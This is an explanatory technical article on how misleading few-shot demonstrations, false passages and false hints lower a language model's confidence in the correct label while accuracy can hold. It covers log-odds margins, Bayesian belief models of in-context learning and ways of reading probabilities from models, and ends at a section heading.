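# Measuring model confidence and accuracy when prompts contain misleading examples

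## What are misleading examples, confidence and accuracy?

A large language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Users often put a few worked examples before their question to show what kind of answer they want. Examples that are wrong, or right but unrepresentative, can push the model towards a wrong answer. Even when the answer stays right, the model may give it a lower probability. Researchers who study misleading prompts therefore measure both accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right, and confidence, which is the probability the model gives its answers.

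A worked input and answer of this kind is a demonstration. The following prompt has four demonstrations and then a review for the model to label:

```
Review: The cast is superb.              Label: positive
Review: I wanted my money back.          Label: negative
Review: Dull from the first scene.       Label: negative
Review: I laughed all the way through.   Label: positive
Review: A warm and clever film.          Label:
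```

The second prompt has the same reviews in the same order, with every label swapped:

```
Review: The cast is superb.              Label: negative
Review: I wanted my money back.          Label: positive
Review: Dull from the first scene.       Label: positive
Review: I laughed all the way through.   Label: negative
Review: A warm and clever film.          Label:
```

Suppose that a model gives these probabilities to whatever comes after the last "Label:". (They are invented numbers, as are all the others attached to this example.)

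| Next token | After true labels | After swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| "negative" | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| all other tokens together | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"Positive" comes out on top both times, and it is the right answer both times. Only the probabilities have moved.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) write the model's output as $p(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$, which gives the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. After the last "Label:", as at any other position, every token in the vocabulary gets some probability, including "the" and "film", which accounts for the 0.20 in the table.

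To get a verdict on the review, an experimenter keeps only the tokens that stand for labels and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, spell out this procedure. If $C$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ the new input, $Y$ the set of labels and $t_y$ the token for label $y$, then the score of a label is

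$$p(y \mid C, x) = \frac{P(t_y \mid C, x)}{\sum_{y' \in Y} P(t_{y'} \mid C, x)}.$$

For the film review, rescaling gives "positive" a probability of 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95 after the true labels and 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60 after the swapped ones. Rescaling discards the total probability the model put on the two labels, so a model that put 0.006 on "positive" and 0.004 on "negative" would also come out at 0.60. Some labels take up more than one token (one model family splits "subjective" into "subject" and "ive"). For these, Kossen and colleagues use only the probability of the first token, assuming the rest is almost certain to follow.

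The label with the highest score becomes the answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \, p(y \mid C, x).$$

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule, and *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes it in its general definition. Experimenters can choose a different rule, though. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) treats the output as the product of a decoding strategy, which may be greedy (take the most probable token each time) or may draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, usually after excluding the improbable ones.

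Besides the direct method above, Dong and colleagues list two other ways to score a label. One scores the whole text with the candidate label filled in. The other is a reversed score, the probability of the input given the label, such as the probability of a review given the label "positive". When the options are phrases of different lengths, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) mostly compares the likelihood per token, so that long options are not penalized for their length. The same model can give the same answer different probabilities under these methods, so a comparison between a true and a misleading prompt is meaningful only if both are scored the same way.

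The model's weights, the numbers set during training, were the same for both film prompts. Only the text before the question differed. This is in-context learning, a term Brown and colleagues used for the way a model picks up a task from an instruction or a few demonstrations without any update to its weights. Fine-tuning does update the weights, typically on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues typically gave their model, GPT-3, between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into its input. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training. The second is plausible for film reviews, because a model trained on a great deal of text already associates "warm and clever" with praise. Swapped labels conflict with that association.

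### Accuracy, correct-label probability and confidence

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the chosen answer is the true one. On a single question it can only be one or zero. Correct-label probability is the probability that the model gives to the true answer, whether or not the model chooses it. Confidence is the probability of the answer that the model does choose. (Some researchers instead take a certainty that the model states in words or as a number.)

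When the answer is right, correct-label probability and confidence are the same number, which is probably why people mix them up. They separate when the answer is wrong. Suppose the prompt had forty swapped demonstrations in place of four, and that these were enough to turn the answer:

| Demonstrations | P("positive") | P("negative") | Answer | Correct-label probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
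| four, true labels | 0.95 | 0.05 | positive (right) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| four, swapped labels | 0.60 | 0.40 | positive (right) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| forty, swapped labels | 0.10 | 0.90 | negative (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The probability of the correct label falls with each row of the table. Confidence falls and then rises almost to its starting value, so someone who plotted only confidence might conclude that the model had recovered. With two labels, confidence cannot go below 0.5, because one label must have at least half the probability. A drop in confidence is therefore different from a drop in the correct label's probability, and either can happen without the other.

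With more than two labels, the model's confidence and the probability it gives the correct label need not add up to one when it answers wrongly. For example, if the correct label were "positive" and the model gave 0.30 to "positive", 0.25 to "neutral" and 0.45 to "negative", its confidence would be 0.45 and the correct-label probability would be 0.30.

Papers do not always report these quantities under these names. Kossen and colleagues report the average logarithm of the correct label's probability, which they call log likelihood, and entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. Entropy is more like confidence because it does not depend on which label is correct. A probability of 0.90 on the right label gives the same entropy as 0.90 on the wrong one. Calibration is a separate property, which concerns whether answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right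 nine times in ten.

Accuracy can be defined in more than one way. For a task with two labels, Halawi and colleagues count an answer as right when the model gives the true label a higher probability than that label's median over the dataset. This is meant to offset a general leaning towards one label. Under this rule, the film review at 0.60 would count as wrong if "positive" had a median of 0.70, even though "positive" is still the more probable label.

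### Kinds of misleading context

Misleading context is any material in the prompt that favours a wrong answer. It can arise by accident. Halawi and colleagues mention a programmer whose own flawed code in the prompt makes the model more likely to continue with flawed code. In experiments, researchers create misleading context deliberately, in several forms.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Permuted labels | Every positive review has the label "negative", and every negative review has the label "positive". |
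| Random labels | A coin toss decides the label of each review. |
| Partly wrong labels | Of sixteen reviews, twelve have the true label and four have the opposite one. |
| True examples with a deceptive pattern | All the labels are true, but every positive review happens to mention the actors, and the new review complains about them. |
| False passage | A paragraph in the style of an encyclopedia, placed above a question about Australia's capital, names Sydney. |
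| False hint from a user | "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney, but what do you think?" |

Permuted labels follow one consistent rule. In a task from Halawi and colleagues with the classes plant, sport and animal, the rule might label every plant a "sport", every sport an "animal" and every animal a "plant", so "beet" would always be labelled "sport". Having three classes helps distinguish wrong answers that follow the rule from those that don't. A model that calls a new vegetable a "sport" has followed the rule, whereas one that calls it an "animal" is more likely confused.

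Following such a rule may not be a mistake. A user who gives four reviews with swapped labels could equally well be demonstrating an unusual convention, in which case "negative" would be the answer they wanted. Halawi and colleagues treat the swapped labels as errors that a good model should not copy. Kossen and colleagues, in one of their tests, instead expect an ideal learner with enough examples to adopt whatever relation between inputs and labels the prompt contains. Both groups score a model against a fixed set of labels, but the first treats a drop in accuracy on the original labels as a failure, while the second treats it as a sign of learning.

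Random labels give the model no rule to follow, but some are correct by chance. The share that is correct depends on how the labels are drawn. Min and colleagues pick each label with equal probability, so half are correct in a task with two labels. Kossen and colleagues draw from the labels in the task's training set. If 90% of those were "positive", then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the random labels would be correct, so the examples would be much less misleading than the word "random" suggests.

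When only some of the labels are wrong, the experimenter chooses the proportion. Min and colleagues vary the percentage of correct labels from 0 to 100, usually with sixteen demonstrations, and Halawi and colleagues use an even mix of correct and permuted labels. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) includes a variant with a single wrong label, in which the prompt shows one question with a wrong answer and then asks the same question again.

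True examples with a deceptive pattern are harder to guard against because checking the labels reveals no errors. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task in which each of ten demonstrations describes a person taking a bet and asks whether they made the right decision. The right answer depends on the odds, but in all ten demonstrations the good bets also win and the bad bets lose. The final question describes someone who has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5, and who earns the 5. The bet was bad because it loses 46.70 dollars on average, but a model that had learned to judge bets by their outcomes would answer that it was the right decision. Chua and colleagues use a cruder pattern, placing a black square beside the correct option in every demonstration and then beside a wrong option in the final question.

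The pattern need not match the answers so closely. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, distinguish whether a demonstration is correct from whether it is useful. For example, "I can't say this film is wonderful" is correctly labelled "negative", but a prompt full of such sentences may make negation look like part of the task, and so do harm when the next review is plain praise. A demonstration's usefulness depends on the other demonstrations and on the question, so it can't be checked one example at a time, as correctness can.

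False passages and false hints can assert an answer directly, whereas demonstrations only suggest a pattern. Chua and colleagues also test the follow-up "Are you sure?", which invites the model to change its answer without proposing a new one. A model that resists swapped labels might still defer to a confident user, so results for one kind of misleading context are weak evidence about another.

All of these need a control, because a model may get a question wrong without being misled. For demonstrations, the control is the same question in the same format with true labels. For passages and hints, it is usually the question alone. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of each question, with no added context, misleading context, correct context and irrelevant context. The irrelevant version shows how much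 of a change comes from adding any text at all, and the correct version shows whether a model resists misleading context only because it ignores all context.

### What accuracy alone can miss

If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right on clean prompts and 76 on misleading ones, it may have lost four correct answers, or lost fourteen and gained ten. In the second case, the misleading material overturned 17.5% of the answers that were right before. Sun and colleagues report this percentage because the change in accuracy can hide such losses. But it counts only answers that change, so it misses cases like the film review at 0.60, where the model's answer stayed the same.

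The drop in confidence doesn't matter to someone who reads only the top label, but many systems also use the confidence. For example, a company might file reviews automatically when confidence is at least 0.80 and send the rest to an employee. It would file the film review automatically after the true labels, but send it to an employee after the swapped ones. If the company also raises an alarm whenever the probability of "negative" reaches 0.30, the swapped labels would cause a false alarm about a happy customer. If it estimates the number of unhappy customers by adding up the probabilities of "negative", a thousand reviews like this one would give an estimate of 400 with the swapped labels and 50 with the true ones, even though accuracy is 100% in both cases.

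Repeated sampling also shows this change. Suppose a user samples the model's label five times independently from the two rescaled probabilities and takes the majority. The majority is right 99.9% of the time when the correct label's probability is 0.95, and about 68% of the time when it is 0.60. With a single draw, the chance of a right answer equals the correct label's probability, so a tester who scored one random draw per review instead of the top label would see accuracy fall from 95% to 60%.

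## How can the probability of the correct answer fall while accuracy holds?

A model that outputs its most probable label answers correctly whenever the correct label has the highest probability, however small its lead. Misleading demonstrations can therefore remove most of that lead without changing accuracy.

### The log-odds margin

The log-odds margin measures this lead. It is the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability divided by the probability of its strongest rival:

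$$m = \log \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{rival}}}.$$

The answer is right when $m$ is above zero and wrong when it is below. With only two labels, the rival's probability is $1 - p_{\text{correct}}$, and solving for the correct label's probability gives

$$p_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}} = \sigma(m).$$

This is the logistic function. It converts a margin of 0 to a probability of 0.50, a margin of 2 to 0.88 and a margin of −2 to 0.12, and it flattens out towards 1 for large positive margins and towards 0 for large negative ones.

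Suppose that misleading demonstrations lower the margin by some amount $d$. The correct label's probability then falls from $\sigma(m)$ to $\sigma(m - d)$, however small $d$ is, but the answer changes only if $d$ is larger than $m$. In the film example, the margin fell from log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, a drop of 2.54. A further drop of just over 0.41 would have changed the answer.

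The same shift lowers the probability more near the threshold than far from it. A shift of 1.2 takes a question with a margin of 3 from 0.95 to 0.86, but it takes one with a margin of 1.5 from 0.82 to 0.57. A model that was more certain to begin with can therefore look more resistant than another, even when the context shifted both models' margins equally. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which measures how models respond to genuine evidence, avoids this problem by reporting the change in log-odds from the model's starting belief. It uses decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. The swapped labels moved the film review by 11 decibans.

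### Five questions

Take five questions with two labels each. After true demonstrations, the margins are 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and −1, so the model gets the first four right. Suppose misleading demonstrations subtract the same amount from every margin. The table gives the correct label's probability on each question, and the averages.

| Margin after true demonstrations | No shift | Shift of 1.2 | Shift of 3.5 |
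|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| **Mean correct-label probability** | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| **Accuracy** | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| **Mean confidence** | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

After a shift of 1.2, the smallest of the four positive margins is still 0.3, so accuracy stays at 80% while the mean correct-label probability drops from 0.77 to 0.60. Any shift below 1.5 would leave accuracy alone. Beyond that, answers turn one at a time, as the shift passes 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. (Measures that score the probability itself, such as the Brier score and log loss, register the drop from the start.)

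The context lowers the model's average confidence in its four right answers from 0.89 to 0.73, because it takes probability away from the labels the model chose. It raises confidence in the one wrong answer from 0.73 to 0.90, because there it adds probability to the chosen label. The wrong answer goes from the lowest confidence of the five to the highest, so someone who checks the least confident answers first would no longer start with it.

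The model's mean confidence is 0.81 both at a shift of 0.8, where its accuracy is still 80%, and at a shift of 3.5, where it gets everything wrong.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, observed a threshold of this kind in arithmetic. They gave open models a problem such as 4 × 28 + 15 along with a wrong answer, such as 137, which the prompt presented as coming from a calculator or from the user. They compared the probability of the wrong value with what the model wrote when it always chose the most probable token. The models wrote the wrong value on 78% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, when its probability was above one half, and on 2% to 7% when it was below. The step isn't perfectly sharp, and it need not be, because the most probable of many possible numbers can have a probability well below one half.

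### Several rivals, cancelling changes and sampling

With more than two labels, the correct label can lose probability without losing any of its margin. Suppose that a model sorts news stories into four topics and gives a football story 0.60 for "sport", 0.20 for "business" and 0.10 each for "politics" and "science". After some demonstrations with random labels, it gives 0.50 to "sport" and one sixth to each of the others. "Sport" was three times as probable as its strongest rival before and it still is, but its probability has fallen by 0.10. Each rival $j$ has its own margin $m_j$, and the correct label's probability depends on all of them:

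$$p_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j}}.$$

With four labels, the correct one can be the most probable with a probability barely above 0.25. If a misleading context shifts probability evenly to the three wrong labels, the correct label's probability can therefore fall a long way before the model's answer changes. If the context shifts probability mainly to one wrong label, a much smaller fall is enough to change the answer.

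Accuracy can also hold because the model gets as many questions newly right as newly wrong. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a model assigns the correct one a probability of 0.90 on seven questions and 0.45 on three, so its accuracy is 70%. The misleading context lowers that probability to 0.20 on two of the seven and raises it to 0.55 on two of the three. Accuracy is still 70%, but the mean probability of the correct label falls from 0.77 to 0.65 because the decreases are larger than the increases.

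Kawada and Kellis found that showing models a wrong answer close to the true one raised the rate of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems that the models almost never solved alone. On problems that they usually solved alone, it cut the rate from 76% to 22%. Overall accuracy on a test set that mixes easy and hard problems could hide much of both changes.

The third case depends on how the tester scores answers rather than on the context. If the tester scores randomly drawn labels instead of top labels, the fall in probability appears as a fall in accuracy. The size of that fall depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature $T$, a two-label margin of $m$ becomes $m/T$. Temperature 1 leaves the margin unchanged, so expected accuracy equals the mean correct-label probability. On the five questions above, the shift of 1.2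 would lower expected accuracy from 77% to 60% at temperature 1 and from 80% to 64% at temperature 0.7. Near temperature zero, the draw almost always gives the top label, and accuracy would be 80% before and after the shift.

### A Bayesian model of the shift

So far the size of the shift has been an assumption. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how it grows with the number of demonstrations. They describe the model's output as a Bayesian weighing of two hypotheses about the prompt. One is that its labels follow the demonstrated rule (for example, that "positive" and "negative" have changed places), and the other is that they don't. Bayes' rule has a simple form in log-odds:

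$$\text{log-odds of the rule} = \text{log prior odds} + \text{log-likelihood ratio}.$$

The prior odds measure how plausible the rule was before the model saw any demonstrations. Their logarithm, $b$, is negative for a rule that training made improbable, such as labeling praise "negative".

The likelihood ratio expresses how much better the rule explains the demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every label that it gets wrong. If all $N$ demonstrations have swapped labels, the swapped rule gets none wrong and the usual rule gets all $N$ wrong, so the evidence should grow in proportion to $N$. Earlier measurements, however, had found that additional examples help a model's predictions less and less, roughly as a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore give the $n$-th demonstration a weight of $A n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$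 between 0 and 1. Adding these weights up from 1 to $N$ gives approximately $\frac{A}{1-\alpha} N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\gamma$ for the constant in front, the result is

$$\text{log-odds of the rule} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The rule and its alternative are equally probable when this is zero, which happens at the crossover point

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

(One equation in the paper has a minus sign in front of the whole expression, which would make the rule less probable with every example that supports it. The form above agrees with the paper's own definition of belief and with its final model. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same crossover formula, also with a negative $b$ for initial scepticism.)

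When there are two labels and the demonstrated rule swaps them, the correct label's margin is this expression with the sign reversed. With $b = -3$, $\gamma = 0.75$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the margin is $3 - 0.75\sqrt{N}$ and the crossover is at $(3/0.75)^2 = 16$ demonstrations.

| Swapped demonstrations | Margin of the correct label | Correct-label probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.95 | right |
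| 4 | 1.5 | 0.82 | right |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.68 | right |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| 36 | −1.5 | 0.18 | wrong |

The first four demonstrations reduce the margin by 1.5, and the next twelve remove the remaining 1.5. Accuracy on the question does not change until the margin is gone. Between 15 and 17 demonstrations, the answer goes from right to wrong, while the probability of the correct answer falls only from 0.52 to 0.48. The crossover is also sensitive to the prior. Because later demonstrations have so little weight, doubling $b$ to −6 would move the crossover from 16 demonstrations to 64, rather than to the 32 expected if all demonstrations had equal weight.

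If each of the five questions has its own starting margin but the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, the formula predicts that the four initially correct answers cross over at 16, about 11, about 7 and 4 demonstrations. After three demonstrations, accuracy is still 80%, although the mean correct-label probability has already fallen to 0.58. By seventeen, every answer is wrong. Accuracy can therefore decline gradually over a dataset even when the change on each question is sudden.

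An accuracy near 50% is also hard to interpret, because very different probabilities can produce it. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that eight demonstrations with swapped labels lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, from above 90% to between 47% and 48% on two-label sentiment classification. The experiment recorded only the model's answers, so the probability of the correct label might have been close to 0.5 for every review, or near 0.95 for half of them and near 0.05 for the other half. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn the swapped rule from a prompt, but under the belief model, eight demonstrations may have been too few.

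### How well the belief model fits

Bigelow and colleagues mostly tested personas. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions of the form "would you say this?", answered as a particular character, such as a narcissist, would answer them. They then measured the probability of the character's answer, "Yes" or "No", on a new question. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In their formula, steering adds a term proportional to its strength, so it moves the crossover point without changing how the effect of demonstrations accumulates. With four fitted parameters, the formula's predictions correlated with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's probabilities at $r = 0.98$, averaged over five personas.

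The test closest to misleading labels used sentences from financial news, which are usually labeled positive, neutral or negative. The demonstrations rotated these labels, so each sentiment was consistently given the label of another. The formula predicted the probability of the rotated label with a held-out correlation of 0.96. The model needed many more demonstrations to adopt the rotated labels than to adopt a persona.

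That correlation is high, but it is weak evidence that measurements with up to 32 false demonstrations can predict a model's behavior with 128. The held-out data came from steering strengths left out of the fit, but at prompt lengths the fit had already covered.

Tasks with rotated labels raise a further problem because they have three labels, so one minus the probability of the rotated label covers both the correct label and the third one. If the rotated label had probability 0.45, the correct label 0.35 and the third label 0.20, the language model would already be answering wrongly, but the formula would place it before the crossover. For such tasks, $N^*$ marks the point where the false rule has half of the probability, and accuracy may have fallen before then. *Belief or Circuitry?* extends the mathematical model to several competing hypotheses and proposes that more complex ones start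 with lower prior odds. If so, an intricate relabelling should need more demonstrations than a plain swap.

Each value in the fit was also an average over 100 prompts, and an average can be smooth when the individual curves aren't. If the correct label's probability dropped abruptly from 0.95 to 0.05 on every prompt, but after a different number of demonstrations each time, the average would still form a gradual S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their model fits averages better than raw data, so $N^*$ is not a reliable forecast for a single question.

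Finally, the researchers mostly tested small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They repeated the persona tests on Llama-3.1-70B, where the formula fitted equally well ($r = 0.98$) and the model took on the persona after only a few examples, but they report no rotated-label result for that model.

### Other accounts of how evidence accumulates

The discount on later demonstrations is the least certain part of the formula. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, also start from Bayes' rule but let every example count equally, so the log-odds between hypotheses change in a straight line with $N$. To see what difference this makes, suppose that both accounts have the same starting probability and the same crossover at 16 demonstrations:

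| Swapped demonstrations | Correct-label probability with discounted evidence | Correct-label probability with equal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

If each additional false demonstration counts less than the one before, most of the drop in confidence comes early, and a tester who tried only four would see a clear drop. If every demonstration counts equally, the same tester would see little change, and confidence would fall much more steeply after the crossover.

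Curve fitting has not settled which is closer to the truth. Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian law and three non-Bayesian curves to seven models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged from 16.0% to 16.8% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Their law did better on small models they had trained on artificial text. After being fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% to 11.4% for the others. They conclude that the behaviour of real models is compatible with Bayesian learning, but don't claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian.

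There is evidence that language models aren't strictly Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a model has read the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovery. If it first invents more patients and then predicts, its predictions should still average 60% over many repetitions, because the invented patients add no new information. In experiments on synthetic data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings, and their predictions drifted as the invented sequences grew longer. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. The formula $b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ can still summarize a measured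 curve well, but these results count against taking $b$ literally as a prior belief inside the model.

Both formulas also let the log-odds grow without limit, but in a different theory they have a limit. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2024) models inputs as points in two clusters, one for each label. Pre-training supplies an initial estimate of each cluster's centre, and the demonstrations pull that estimate towards their own average. Once the estimate reaches that average, further demonstrations no longer change it.

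In a one-dimensional example, positive reviews are centred at +1 and negative ones at −1, reviews vary around their centre with a variance of 1, and the initial uncertainty about each centre has a variance of 1/8. If $n$ demonstrations per label all have swapped labels and sit at the centres, the estimated centre for "positive" moves to $(8 - n)/(8 + n)$, which reaches 0 after 16 demonstrations in total and then approaches −1. For a strongly positive review at +2, the probability of the correct label falls from 0.97 to 0.77 after eight demonstrations in total and 0.50 after sixteen, and it never falls below 0.018. For a milder review at +1, it starts at 0.86 and never falls below 0.12. The probability reaches 0.50 after the same number of demonstrations for both reviews because, in this symmetrical case, the demonstrations scale every margin by the same factor instead of subtracting the same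 amount.

Kawada and Kellis found both scaling and subtraction in their arithmetic experiments. If $m$ is the margin of the true answer over the wrong value before the model sees that value, they describe the margin afterwards as

$$m' = w\,m - t,$$

where $t$ is the push towards the wrong value and $w$ is the weight that the original margin retains. A Bayesian reasoner would have $w = 1$, which is the pure subtraction of the five-question example. In nine open models $w$ lay between 0.20 and 0.65. It was lower when the wrong value appeared to come from a tool than when it came from a user.

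Scaling the five margins by $w = 0.4$, with no shift, gives 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4. Accuracy stays at 80% and the mean correct-label probability falls to 0.65, close to the result of the 1.2 shift. But confidence in the wrong answer falls from 0.73 to 0.60, whereas subtraction raised it to 0.90. An experimenter can therefore tell scaling from subtraction by looking at questions the model already got wrong. Scaling by any positive factor leaves every answer unchanged, so a context that only shrinks margins could keep lowering confidence without changing accuracy.

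In the arithmetic experiments, suggesting a wrong value raised its log-probability by 7 to 36, depending on the model. Even an increase of 7 would overturn all four correct answers among the five questions. Offering a number as the answer to the question being asked is a much more direct suggestion than a mislabelled review, so demonstrations probably do not produce increases of this size.

Kawada and Kellis's equation also predicts how repeated evidence combines. If each new message acts on the margin left by the previous one, then after two messages the original margin has a weight of $w^2$, and the push from the first message has shrunk to $w$ times its original size. Messages that agree should therefore have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, and later messages should count for more. Tests with two messages matched both predictions, although an exact repeat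 added much less than a different message with the same answer. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues includes only the number of demonstrations, so it can't account for order or repetition. It implies that sixteen copies of one mislabelled review would do as much damage as sixteen different ones.

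## How is confidence read from a language model?

Researchers can get a probability from a model in several ways, though their access to the model limits which ones they can use. The choice of method affects the results, so the same misleading demonstrations can appear to lower the probability of the correct answer under one method and raise it under another.

### Single-token labels

The most direct measure of confidence is the label's probability among all tokens in the vocabulary, $P(t_y \mid C, x)$. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can read it exactly. API providers may return log-probabilities, or "logprobs". Google's version covers only the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). If the correct label isn't among them, the researcher learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed.

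This probability depends on the model's preference between the labels, but also on how likely any label is to come next. Write $M$ for the total probability of the labels and $p(y \mid C, x)$ for the rescaled probability from the film example. Then

$$P(t_y \mid C, x) = M \, p(y \mid C, x).$$

Because rescaling discards $M$, it can hide an effect:

| Prompt | P("positive") | P("negative") | $M$ | Rescaled P("positive") |
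|---|---|---|---|---|
| True demonstrations | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Misleading demonstrations | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The correct label's probability has fallen by four fifths, but the rescaled value is unchanged. If the model wrote freely, it would produce one of the two labels 40% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second.

The readings can also move in opposite directions, because mislabelled examples still show the model what format the answer should take. Suppose that with no demonstrations at all, the film review gets 0.06 for "positive" and 0.02 for "negative". After the four swapped demonstrations it got 0.48 and 0.32. The correct label's raw probability has risen eightfold, while its rescaled probability has fallen from 0.75 to 0.60. Someone who looked only at raw probabilities might conclude that the wrong labels helped. Comparing with four true demonstrations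 avoids the mistake in this case, because $M$ is 0.80 in both prompts and the drop from 0.76 to 0.48 has to come from the labels. It is safest to report $M$ alongside the rescaled probability. (Halawi and colleagues do plot it, though by layer of the model and not by number of demonstrations.)

### Longer answers

For an answer of $L$ tokens, the usual score is the sum of their log-probabilities:

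$$S(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(a_i \mid C, x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

An answer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly that text. To score an answer that the model didn't choose, the researcher has to supply the text and get back the probabilities of its tokens. An API that returns probabilities only for text the model generates doesn't allow this.

Dividing the sum by $L$ gives the per-token score that Brown and colleagues used to avoid penalising long answers, but this score can favour a long answer because its later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. For example, one answer might be a single token with probability 0.30, and another a three-token name whose tokens have probabilities 0.20, 0.95 and 0.95. The summed score favours the single token, with a probability of 0.30 against 0.18, but the per-token score favours the name, whose tokens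 have a geometric mean probability of 0.57.

Dividing by length also changes the scale. If all the answers have the same length $L$, dividing by it has the same effect as a temperature of $L$. When one seven-token answer leads another by 14 in summed log-probability, it is nearly certain, but its lead per token is only 2, which read as log-odds gives a probability of 0.88. Length-normalised scores can rank answers, but they are a poor measure of confidence.

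Neither score groups answers by meaning, so the probability of a single answer is split between wordings such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". A false statement can also have high token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the ones before.

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, asked models to pick the one correct candidate from a numbered list, which they lengthened from 5 to 160 candidates. They scored each candidate by the summed log-probability of its number between two fixed tags, and defined the "gold margin" as the correct candidate's score minus that of its strongest rival. The margin shrank as the list grew. To check whether this result depended on the choice of score, they repeated the analysis with length-normalised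 scores and with probabilities on HotpotQA, where the model has to find the right passage for a question. The table gives the length-normalised margins, along with accuracies from a run on 1,000 questions.

| Model | Margin, 5 candidates | Margin, 160 candidates | Accuracy, 5 candidates | Accuracy, 160 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.97 | 0.80 | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | −0.10 | 95.3% | 62.2% |
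| Phi-4-mini | 0.75 | −0.45 | 88.0% | 28.7% |

The margin shrank under every score. Length normalisation was a weak test, though, because every answer had six to eight tokens, and dividing all the scores by nearly the same number can't change much.

Summed scores and probabilities agree less well on which candidate's score changed. With summed scores, the strongest rival stayed roughly level while the correct candidate fell sharply, so Lin and colleagues attribute the shrinking margin mainly to falling confidence in the correct answer. With probabilities, the correct candidate fell from 0.88 to 0.44 in one model, but its strongest rival rose from 0.11 to 0.22. In log-odds, these two changes contribute equally to the smaller margin. The rival's rise may be a product of the rescaling, since the probabilities must add up to one and another candidate's must rise when the correct candidate's falls.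 Rescaling doesn't change the margin between two candidates, but the rescaled values can't be used to tell whether one fell or the other rose.

Nothing in these lists was misleading, and accuracy fell along with the margin, so the study is mainly useful here as a check on the measurement. It also controls for prompt length, which matters because misleading material usually makes a prompt longer. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of neutral filler changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by at most 2 points on HotpotQA, but lowered it by up to 8.5 points on a medical diagnosis task.

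### Correcting for a general preference between labels

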